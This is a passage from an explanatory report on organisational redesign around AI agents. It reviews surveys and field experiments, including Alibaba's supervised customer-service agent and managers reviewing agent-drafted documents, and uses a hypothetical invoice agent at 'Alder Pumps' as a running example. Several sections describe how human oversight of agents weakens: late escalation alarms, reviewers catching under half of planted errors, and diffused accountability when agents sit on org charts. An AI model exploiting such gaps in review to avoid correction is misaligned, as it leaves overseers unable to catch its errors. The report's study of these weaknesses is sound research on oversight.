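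The comparison may also partly reflect differences in ambition, because a manager who has never thought seriously about AI has no reason to list missing expertise as an obstacle. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers found no significant link between expertise and productivity in two groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use.

The later gains are modest. Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those one standard deviation higher on AI use in 2017 grew employment by 0.8% more, revenue by about 0.5% more and output per worker by about 0.3% more. The researchers think these figures are probably slightly too high because some differences remain between early adopters and other firms. They also can't tell when a typical firm recovers its early losses.

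The losses were mainly at plants at least 25 years old, as David's history would suggest. Younger plants showed no clear loss, although the estimates for them are imprecise. The older plants also gave up some structured management practices, such as setting production targets and reviewing performance against them. The steepest declines were in reviews of performance figures by ordinary staff and in how many employees knew the targets.

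McElheran and colleagues estimate that giving up these practices explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. They multiply the decline in the practices by the effect such practices had on productivity in an earlier experiment in Indian factories. An estimate based on American plants gives a similar answer. The share is rough. In an April 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues put it at one-third, and the larger productivity loss at about 60 percentage points instead of 44%.

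This evidence complicates the case for redesign. The old plants changed how they worked, and part of that change seems to have hurt them. They lost routines that had let people on the factory floor notice problems and pass them on. Alder could make the same mistake if its clerks stopped their weekly meetings on disputed invoices because the agent now settled most disputes.

Plants that monitored targets and performance figures more closely used more AI, but plants that tied pay and promotion to results used less, possibly because people whose pay depends on this month's output don't welcome a technology that may lower output at first. The survey shows only a correlation, so changing the pay scheme might not change how much AI a plant uses.

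The surveys also predate agents. The dip might be shallower for an invoice agent, because changing an approval limit is much easier than rearranging a production line. But an invoice agent can also send payments, unlike a forecasting tool that recommends a maintenance date.

### Firms with fewer managers

Startups built around AI from the beginning do not have to reorganise an older structure. The INSEAD working paper *AI-Native Firms* compares them with other startups of the same industry and age group, using companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and American firms that received their first venture funding between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer people. Their share of engineers was 13% greater, their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. Investors nevertheless valued them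 about as highly as the others.

The working paper treats this as a sign that each employee creates more value. It might be, but a startup's valuation depends on what investors expect from it, and investors in those years were eager to back AI. The paper also attributes much of the pattern to what the firms sell. A company whose product answers legal questions with AI can serve more customers without hiring more lawyers. Alder sells pumps, and an invoice agent won't change how many people it takes to make a pump. The startups also didn't redesign anything, so their success, if it lasts, is weak evidence about whether an established firm could achieve the same by removing a layer of managers.

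Most established firms have not tried this kind of redesign. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the biggest changes were still largely confined to technology-forward companies, and that many others lacked the systems to automate coordination on a large scale.

When a firm needs fewer managers, decisions may stay with the remaining managers or move down to staff. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) distinguishes technology that helps managers supervise from technology that makes supervision less necessary. A dashboard that lets one manager watch twice as many clerks reduces the number of managers needed, but the remaining ones decide as much as before. A shared tool that lets a clerk and a warehouse worker sort out a missing delivery between themselves also reduces the need for managers, but it moves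 some decisions down to the staff.

They tested the second case with Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, which teams use to plan and track shared work. They studied 3,017 listed American companies between 2010 and 2019, and counted a company as a user once its job advertisements asked for experience with one of the tools. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3% relative to similar companies. In a firm with 200 managers among 1,000 staff, that would mean about six fewer managers. Advertisements for non-managers used 5% more words associated with making one's own decisions and asked for 7% more collaborative skills.

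The adopters mostly expanded their other staff faster than their management. The companies had not been diverging before they adopted the tools, and Tableau, a data-visualisation program, had no such effect. Both facts make it more likely that the tools contributed to the change. But a job advertisement records what an employer wants from a recruit, and managers may still make all the decisions after the recruit starts work.

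An AI agent could centralise authority or spread it. If Alder's agent sends every exception to the manager with a summary, the manager can handle more of them and authority becomes more centralised. If it sends the same evidence to the clerk who knows the supplier, and the approval rule lets that clerk settle the exception, authority spreads. Gulati and colleagues didn't study one tool set up in both ways, so this is an extension of their theory. It suggests that Alder should decide who receives exceptions before it concludes how many managers it needs.

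### What Microsoft's 67% measures

Surveys of AI users are more recent than the company statistics, and some include questions specifically about agents. But they rely on people's own accounts of how much AI helps them.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries. Its best-known result is that organisational factors account for 67% of AI's reported impact and individual factors for 32%. This does not prove that redesign matters twice as much as skill.

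Microsoft trained a statistical model to predict how much impact each worker said AI was having, based on 29 factors. Ten describe the workplace, nine describe the worker's own attitudes and behaviour, and ten are characteristics such as industry and job level. Microsoft then measured each factor's importance by permutation, which means shuffling that factor's values, such as the answers about managers, among the respondents and seeing how much worse the predictions become. The worse they become, the more the model relied on that factor. The workplace factors made up 67% of the total importance, and characteristics such as industry and job level made up about 1%.

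So the 67% describes what helps to predict people's answers. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI's benefit comes from the organisation, or that reorganising would produce any benefit. Microsoft acknowledges in its notes on method that the relationships are "statistical associations, not causal effects", although it refers to "AI's real impact" in the main text.

The caution is warranted because each respondent answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who is happy at work may rate both the manager and the AI highly. The impact score includes feeling in control, having better career prospects and being more likely to stay with the employer, all of which a good manager could improve in ways unrelated to AI. The influence could also run the other way, if workers who get impressive results from AI win their managers over.

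The organisational factors Microsoft highlights are culture, manager support, and talent practices such as training. A firm could improve all of these without changing who reports to whom or who may approve a payment, so even taken at face value, the result isn't about redesign in the strict sense.

The survey's figures on incentives are also easy to misread. Only 13% of respondents said their employer rewards them for reinventing work with AI even if results aren't met. GeekWire, a technology news site, described this as being rewarded for "using and experimenting with AI", which is much broader. An employer that rewards only successful redesigns would not count towards the 13%. Still, 45% said it felt safer to concentrate on current goals than to redesign work, as one would expect if failure goes unrewarded. Just 26% said their leaders were clearly and consistently aligned on AI. Leaders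 were about twice as likely as employees to say that reinvention is rewarded whatever the outcome (21% against 10%), so surveying only executives would give a more favourable picture.

Microsoft also concludes that most organisations are failing to keep up with their workers. Its evidence includes an index in which only 19% of respondents scored high on both their own readiness and their organisation's. But "high" means clearly above the median, so only a minority could be in that group however ready everyone was. A better comparison, which favours Microsoft's conclusion, is between the 10% who were well ahead of their organisations and the 5% whose organisations were well ahead of them. However, half of respondents were in the middle and not classified.

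Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings, and it published a product announcement based on them that recommends its Agent 365 software for managing agents and its 365 E7 subscription. GeekWire, whose own series on agents is sponsored by the consultancy Accenture, points out this interest and adds that the survey left out people who don't use AI at work. The survey would therefore have missed any employees whose firm's rules or culture had kept them from using AI at all.

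### Believing in AI and handing it work

In *Delegating to AI* (June 2026), Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups, which had 16 employees on average. They asked how many more people each firm would need to produce the same work without generative AI. The average answer was 55% more, pulled up by a few very large answers. The median was 17%, and about 30% of founders said they would need nobody extra.

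Founders whose firms used AI formally, by deliberately building it into workflows, said they would need 91% more employees without it, on average. Where use was informal, with staff using AI when they found it convenient, the average was 24%. For a firm of 16, that means about fifteen extra people compared with about four. The formal users were also more likely to say that they had put off hiring, looked for different skills, trained staff or created new roles.

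The gains version predicts this pattern, but there are at least two other explanations. A founder who finds that AI saves a lot of work has a good reason to build it into the workflow, so the gains may have come first. A founder who has spent months rebuilding the firm around AI may also be inclined to believe it was worth it. Nobody measured how many people these firms would really have needed. A field experiment that encourages randomly chosen startups to reorganise around AI would better separate these explanations.

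Colaiacovo and Koning tested in an experiment whether founders hold back from delegating to AI because they doubt its performance. They asked each founder how often AI could handle customer-service questions as well as a skilled person, and how likely the founder would be to give the work to a person, to AI, or to a person working with AI. They then randomly showed founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance and measured their beliefs and preferences again.

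Founders put the chance that they would give the work to a person with AI at 74%, compared with 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. Seeing the optimistic information rather than the pessimistic version raised their rating of AI's ability by about five percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about four. But founders who agreed about AI's ability still differed widely in what they would let it do, and their beliefs explained less than half of the variation.

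By the simple rule for when review is worthwhile, the remainder may reflect differences in stakes as well as temperament. Two founders may agree that AI gets 2% of answers wrong but face very different losses, because one sells a $5 app and the other handles patients' records, so they would be right to delegate differently. The experiment can't separate a sensible response to higher stakes from simple reluctance to delegate. It also asked founders what they would do with customer service rather than observing what they did.

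### Managers with something to lose

In most firms, managers below the founder decide how a team uses AI, and they may have real authority over it regardless of what executives have announced. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Pakistani football factories in which workers kept out a cost-saving technology by misleading the owners about it.

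To see what influences managers, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people with supervisory responsibilities in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Most of the managers already liked AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, so the video told them little new. It did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams used it less or their executives gave it less support.

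The video about job losses had a large effect in the opposite direction, reducing managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That left about two-thirds of them below the average of the neutral group. They also planned for slightly fewer staff. This combination is unexpected, since a manager who thinks AI will replace people might want more AI along with fewer people. The reaction was strongest among managers who had been planning to hire.

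Merritt and colleagues measured the intentions of paid online survey participants just after they watched a video. A manager whose director has already bought the software may behave differently a month later. Still, the result gives some support to one part of the redesign claim, that people's own prospects affect whether they will cooperate. If nobody has told Alder's accounts-payable manager what will happen to the clerks, articles about AI and unemployment give the manager a reason to find fault with the agent. The experiment didn't test whether a promise about the clerks' jobs would help.

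### What people want to keep for themselves

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

Travel scored 2.40, communication 2.37, workplace tasks 1.96 and mental health 1.51. People wanted to hand over the whole task in 25% of communication cases and 11% of workplace cases. On average, they trusted a person, or a person working with AI, more than an AI agent alone, which matches the founders' preference for collaboration.

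Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more when they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors. As with Microsoft's survey, these are correlations between answers the same people gave at the same time, so experience with AI might build trust, or people who already trust AI might be more likely to try it.

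Wheeler and colleagues call the preferred arrangement bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One participant wanted something close to an approval rule, with the agent acting "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the classifiable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. More asked for help or collaboration (66%) or for the agent to carry out the task itself (48%), and many asked for both.

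People may care about approval despite the low figure, because the question asked how the AI should perform the task, and some may have assumed that an agent would ask before spending their money. Still, a firm can't expect users to say, without being asked, where approval points should go. The survey also concerned people's own tasks, and most participants had a favourable attitude to AI. A clerk at Alder might let an agent book a holiday but object if it accepted new bank details, because the clerk's name is on the payment.

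## Field experiments inside firms

Colaiacovo and Koning's founder survey did not establish whether reorganising around AI caused the gains founders reported. An experiment that randomly assigns the new arrangement can help to settle this. Koning had already helped to run one with startups, and Alibaba has tested an AI agent by assigning it at random to nearly half of a group of customer-service workers. Both experiments support parts of the redesign claim, but neither compares an agent in an unchanged firm with the same agent in a redesigned one.

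### Teaching startups how others had reorganised

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 startups in an online programme that the business school INSEAD began in September 2025. They asked whether firms have good AI tools but don't know where in their work the tools would create value, a difficulty they call the mapping problem.

All the startups received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the working paper, the two groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control startups studied ordinary business topics such as customer profiles, while the 255 treated startups studied companies that had reorganised around AI. One had automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers, and another had let a single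 product manager release new features without an engineering team.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI workshops |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more, or about 2.7 extra per startup |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher, or 11 percentage points |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

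The extra uses were mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, uses that founders apparently think of without help.

The largest revenue gains came at the 90th percentile and above, so the average can overstate the gain for a typical startup. In a hypothetical group of 100 startups, 90 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $40,000 each. If the top ten rise to $84,000 each and the others stay the same, average revenue becomes 1.9 times as high. The real effect was probably less lopsided, but a typical founder still shouldn't expect the workshops to double the startup's revenue.

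The pre-registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of the startup's progress, and survival six months after the programme. The number of uses clearly rose, but this is the least surprising result, because the workshops explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm and the founders reported their own uses.

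The paper's summary also reports that each extra use raised revenue by 26%. This figure spreads the same revenue gain across the extra uses, so it isn't separate evidence. Increasing revenue by 26% about 2.7 times over multiplies it by roughly 1.9. The figure also relies on the assumption that the workshops affected revenue only by adding uses of AI, but a founder might also have picked up a pricing idea from one of the case studies.

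The result on capital has a similar problem. The registered measure was how much investment founders expected to need, and some may have given lower estimates because they had just read a case study about a company that used automation to put off raising venture capital. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* presents the result as proof that AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in inputs.

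### What the startups say about redesign

The experiment is good evidence that firms gain more from AI when they rearrange their work. Both groups had the same tools and technical training, but the group that also learned how other firms had rearranged their work did better.

The experiment doesn't establish that redesign is necessary. The control startups, which didn't see the case studies, still found about six uses for AI each, and roughly six in ten had paying customers. The experiment also assigned startups to receive information, not to change their jobs or reporting lines, so a founder could attend every workshop and change neither.

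The researchers also did not isolate delegation to agents. Their count of uses could include both a tool that drafts a strategy document and an agent that runs a process. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one startup that delegated on a large scale, turning the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff into a chain of AI modules. The average results don't show how such startups fared against those that used AI only for advice, and they include no count of costly errors, which a test of the necessity version would need.

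The discovery version is partly right. These founders were already using AI when they changed their plans, and the exercise was based on the assumption that good uses are hard to find. But other firms' discoveries were useful to them, so a firm doesn't have to learn everything from its own experiments, even though Mollick's remark about the missing playbook might suggest that it does.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an established company. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* that the participants were selected for a high-growth programme, and that their teams and incentives may differ from a manufacturer's. A founder with three colleagues can reassign everyone's work in an afternoon, whereas Alder Pumps would have to consult its auditors first. The older factories that McElheran and colleagues studied also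 lost useful routines when they changed.

### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

Alibaba's experiment is closer to Alder's situation, because its agent dealt directly with customers and carried out standard procedures. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. For the first two weeks, 647 customer-service workers handled all their chats themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised an agent on some chats while the other 345 carried on as before. The data cover 680,676 chats.

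The workers were remote gig workers who answered customers individually. Alibaba limited the agent to what it called AI-eligible chats, which concerned standard problems with a written procedure and made up only 5.8% of the total. Workers in both groups handled all other chats from start to finish.

Each eligible chat had a designated worker who could watch it and who remained responsible for completing it. The agent didn't wait for this person's consent before replying. It worked alone until something triggered an escalation, after which the worker took over the chat and finished it. There were three kinds of escalation:

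- In a technical escalation, a monitoring algorithm detected that the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could handle.
- In an emotional escalation, a second algorithm detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages.
- In a human-initiated escalation, the worker stepped in before either algorithm did.

For ineligible chats, Alibaba paid workers per chat and multiplied the total by a quality bonus. For eligible chats, it paid by volume, whether the agent or the worker resolved the problem, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. Workers therefore had a stronger financial reason to please customers in ineligible chats than to help customers who were unhappy with the agent.

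Alibaba introduced the agent, the supervisory role and this process together, so the experiment measures their combined effect and can't show how the agent would have performed without the new role. It does show that a firm can give an agent frontline work by changing a few hundred people's tasks while keeping the same reporting lines.

### The randomised results

Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed between the first and second halves of August. They measured chat length, the customer's rating from 1 to 5, and whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

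| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI-eligible | 15% shorter | No clear change | 0.41 points lower |
| AI-ineligible | 2% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 points higher |

These durations differ slightly from those in the paper because the paper reports the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages, but the difference is large for some of the later comparisons.

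Customers were clearly less satisfied when the agent handled their chats. Ratings fell by 0.41, a substantial decline given the sample average of 3.57, although only 17% of chats were rated. The agent may also have solved fewer problems, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the main analysis, repeat contacts after eligible chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The two estimates are almost the same, but the hourly one is more precise.

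Ineligible chats also improved, even though the agent never handled them. Wang and colleagues think workers with fewer routine chats had more attention for the others. The activity logs support this only weakly. Workers with the agent spent about six seconds less per chat looking at something else, out of a usual total of more than three minutes. The quality bonus may also have encouraged them to spend any spare attention on the chats where it counted.

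Overall ratings held steady because a small improvement in 94% of chats offset a large decline in the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the decline would outweigh the improvement once eligible chats passed about 18% of the total. The effects might change, since an agent that took over more work would free more of the workers' attention. Still, a firm that sees no change in average satisfaction during a small trial shouldn't assume that the average will hold in a larger rollout.

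The shorter durations don't measure labour saved, either. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, so cutting a minute from one chat doesn't save a minute of working time. Alibaba also paid them for the chats that the agent finished alone.

### When a person took over

Random assignment determined which workers had the agent but not which chats escalated, so Wang and colleagues studied escalation by matching 11,069 of the agent's chats with chats that control workers had handled alone. The matched chats concerned the same kinds of problem and began with similar levels of annoyance and urgency, and the workers had similar past performance. These results are less secure than the randomised ones because matched chats can still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

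| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

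After a technical escalation, the worker generally put things right. The customer waited longer but was about as satisfied as customers who dealt with a person throughout, and was no more likely to come back. After an emotional escalation, the chat took 50% longer and still ended badly. Results for chats where the worker stepped in first were between these two.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. The emotional alarm tended to go off late, when the customer was already angry, while technical alarms and workers' own interventions came earlier. Workers also made less effort after an emotional alarm, sending about nine messages instead of ten and taking the initiative less often. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

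This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how badly the rescues went. A chat enters the emotional group only if the customer becomes upset, while its match is a chat that began the same way, and many of those went smoothly. Some of the 0.93-point decline would therefore appear even if the workers had handled every rescue perfectly. The sorting also affects the result for early intervention, since workers may have stepped into chats they thought they could save. A firm could test timing properly by making the emotional alarm more sensitive for randomly chosen chats, though it would also have to count the extra false alarms.

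The sorting should favour the agent in chats that were never escalated, because neither the algorithms nor the worker noticed a problem in them. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points lower. Since these customers didn't come back more often, Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated rather than its solutions. The monitoring may also have missed customers who were unhappy but polite.

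When each decline is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings came from chats that no person took over, and less than a fifth came from emotional escalations. Even if every human takeover had gone perfectly, Alibaba would still have had most of its dissatisfied customers. An escalation rule helps only with the problems that trigger it, so the case for sampling Alder's small invoices applies equally to chats that never escalate.

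The agent dates from May 2024, and models have improved greatly since. The 44% share of technical escalations is probably the most outdated number, because a current agent could follow a customer who changes the subject. Its tone may have improved as well. The findings about attention, late alarms and pay depend more on people and will probably hold for longer, though a better agent would leave its supervisors with different and perhaps harder cases.

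### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

All 302 workers both supervised the agent and handled their own chats. Alibaba could instead have made some of them full-time supervisors. Wang and colleagues discuss this choice but didn't test it, so what follows is reasoning from their results.

Specialists might notice a customer's irritation sooner, because they wouldn't be in the middle of another conversation. They would also get more practice. The agent's chats produced 972 emotional escalations in 17 days, or about three for each of the 302 workers, which is too few for anyone to get good at calming angry customers.

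The agent handled about 680 chats a day, and workers in the study averaged roughly 45 per working day. If specialists could supervise at that rate, about fifteen would have covered all the chats, and each would have taken over nearly four angry customers a day. Wang and colleagues warn that this could exhaust them emotionally. They also expect specialists to lose their skill gradually, because people who no longer handle ordinary problems forget what a good answer looks like.

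Mixed roles keep those skills in use and may have produced the improvement in ineligible chats. Alibaba could lose that improvement if it split the roles, because the remaining frontline workers would handle only difficult chats, with no lighter ones in between. The drawback of mixed roles is late intervention, which a better emotional alarm might reduce without changing the roles.

The right choice depends on how much harm a late intervention would cause. If most of the agent's errors are technical and a person can fix them at any point, mixed roles have little downside. If an error becomes irreversible within minutes, someone should be watching full time. Alder, with only four clerks, could use both arrangements. All four might share the agent's ordinary exceptions, while one clerk each day checks changed bank details and does nothing else until those checks are finished. Rotating that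 duty would share the practice and the tedium among the clerks, although segregation of duties would still apply.

How staff are paid needs as much thought as their roles. Alibaba measured quality in both types of chat but seems to have rewarded it in only one. Judging Alder's clerks by the number of invoices they close would create the same imbalance.

### Functional boundaries at Procter & Gamble

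Specialised departments exist partly because one person can't know everything. If AI supplies some of the missing knowledge, a firm may need fewer handovers between departments. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024.

The participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as a new product or a new kind of packaging. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Half the individuals and about half the pairs had the tool, along with an hour's training.

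Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both produced a more even mixture when they used it. Since nobody had changed the company's structure beforehand, the benefit came first and the questions about structure came afterwards, as the discovery version predicts.

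The experiment is weaker evidence about decision rights. The tool advised people but didn't act for them, and the proposals were early ideas that managers would still have to choose between. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgment remained valuable for choosing among them. A one-day workshop also can't show what happens after the two departments have hardly talked for a year. The researchers also became more cautious. In the working paper's abstract, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) wrote that the results compelled organisations to "rethink the very structure of collaborative work", but they left this conclusion out of the published abstract.

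GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably help individuals more, but that doesn't make the second person unnecessary. At Alder, an AI tool could explain a purchase contract to a clerk, but it couldn't report that the buyer had agreed to a higher price over the phone.

### How people divide work with an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025, revised October 2026) looks more closely at how partners divide the work. Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 Americans online and randomly paired each with another person or an AI agent. The pairs wrote and illustrated advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, as a human partner could.

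People working with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than human pairs did. The human pairs still made more ads in total, but with twice the labour. Teams with an agent wrote better text but chose worse images, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Better text brought more clicks, and better images seemed to lower the cost of each click. These advantages roughly cancelled out, so ads from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

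The division of work changed without anyone redesigning it. People with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs and delegated 17% more work. They also sent 56% more messages, with more instructions and planning and less small talk. Teams with an agent did better work when they kept to the task, whereas in human pairs friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity. Ju and Aral didn't assign communication styles at random, so capable people may have given clearer instructions.

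The weakness in images is the finding most likely to be outdated, because the agent generated them with DALL-E 3, a model from 2023. The participants were also strangers doing a short task, with no job to protect and no colleague whose work the agent was taking over. People in a firm might be slower to hand over their work, as Merritt and colleagues' results on managers suggest.

The only power Ju and Aral withheld from the agent was submitting a finished ad, so a person had to submit every ad, much as Alder's larger payments need the manager's consent. But people who edit less of the text have less occasion to read it closely before they submit it.

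## Experiments with people who review and approve AI work

Ju and Aral's participants had to submit every advertisement themselves, but an approval step like this protects a firm only if the approver notices what is wrong. In a large experiment from 2026, managers missed more than half of the errors in the documents they reviewed.

### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee or a person

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. These figures are shares of managers, mostly American, not companies.

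About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but the researchers randomly told managers one of three stories about who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using;
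- ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart;
- Alex, a human employee with the same place on the chart.

Across the full sample, the story had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The share of errors caught differed by less than half a percentage point between the AI tool and AI employee groups, with a margin of error of about four points. A large average effect is therefore unlikely. However, about a quarter of the managers in the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had written the drafts, which may have weakened the contrast between the groups.

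Managers who heard the tool story caught only about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. At Alder Pumps, a catch rate of 41% instead of 60% would raise the amount above which review pays for itself from $500 to about $730.

A real approver might do better, with more time and some knowledge of the business. But the experiment put errors in every document, whereas a good agent makes few. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to motivate people to oversee it.

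This could happen at Alder. Suppose the manager values the effort of checking an invoice at $5 and catches 60% of errors. If Alder pays a bonus for each error caught, the bonus has to be about $417 to make checking worthwhile when 2% of invoices are wrong, and about $8,300 when 0.1% are wrong.

### Firms that list agents on the organisation chart

Wiles and colleagues expected the AI-employee story to matter more where it was believable, so they looked separately at managers whose organisation charts already listed AI agents. These managers did react to the story.

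| Outcome, in organisations that list agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another review when asking was risky | 50% | About 72% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

In other organisations, the AI-employee story had little effect on how many errors reviewers caught or how often they asked for another review. The human-employee story did not produce the same pattern either, so the word "employee" alone probably did not cause it.

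Wiles and colleagues think that people check a tool's output as their own work but treat an employee's output as somebody else's. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that someone who calls their spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. The two stories differed in the manager's role as well as the name, because the manager had used the tool but supervised ALEX-3.

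The extra requests for review were sensible, though they look like attempts to shift responsibility. The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. The average manager caught well under half, so asking was usually the better choice. By this measure, the AI-employee story improved these managers' decisions about when to ask by about 17 percentage points.

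A second review might make up for the weaker first one. If a second reviewer caught 37% of the remaining errors, about 49% of all errors would be caught under either story, but the AI-employee group would need 22 more second reviews per 100 managers to reach that figure. A second reviewer who tended to miss the same errors as the first would catch fewer. The experiment stopped before any second review took place, so this is untested.

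### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If the 23% share held among those who finished the experiment, the subgroup had roughly 190 people, or just over 60 per story. The result for further review is statistically the strongest. There is only weak evidence that the effect on blame differed between the two kinds of organisation.

Testing many outcomes in several subgroups also tends to produce a few striking results by chance. At the usual 5% standard, twenty independent comparisons with no real effect would produce one false alarm on average. Planning the analysis in advance reduces this risk. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), mentions field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI as factors in the random assignment, but doesn't mention organisation charts. Its full analysis plan isn't public. According to *Putting AI on the Org Chart*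 (Heil, 2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper, the chart subgroup was not the main one the researchers had planned to study.

The researchers randomly assigned the stories, but firms chose whether to put agents on their charts. Those that did were larger, and 43% of their managers were in the lowest of three ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues found no similar difference in reactions when they divided managers by AI use, technology industry or firm size, but they didn't report the same check for rank. The chart may therefore have caused the stronger reaction, or it may reflect some other difference between the organisations.

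Published accounts also differ on the decline in errors caught. The March 2026 draft reports 16%, but this is the decline in F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a decline of about 19%. An article in Harvard Business Review, as summarised in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gave 18%, and Heil gives 17% for the later version. The article's figures for accountability, down 9 points for the manager and up 8 for the AI, match the draft's. The differences probably reflect different measures or revisions, and they matter much less than the uncertainty in a group this small.

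More seriously, several accounts apply the subgroup's result to everyone. BCG's summary says "managers" identified 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. O’Donnell (2026) says the same of "people" in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* also presents the declines as general. By contrast, Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the differences in the full sample were not significant, and HCAMag says most managers barely changed.

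*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that managers given an AI employee worried 7% more about being replaced. In the March draft, the story had no significant effect on worries about job security, but in the earlier survey those worries were correlated with how managers' own leaders talked about AI.

If the subgroup result is real, it complicates the case for redesign, because giving an agent a formal position would be a structural change that weakens oversight. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent an accountable human owner and setting minimum standards for important reviews, but they tested neither measure. Alder could easily avoid the risk by keeping its invoice agent off its organisation chart and listing the person who answers for it.

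### Clearer records of what an agent did

A firm might instead try to raise the catch rate by showing approvers a better record of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with twelve people. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and a person can edit its plan, take over or approve important actions. The system displays a record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots.

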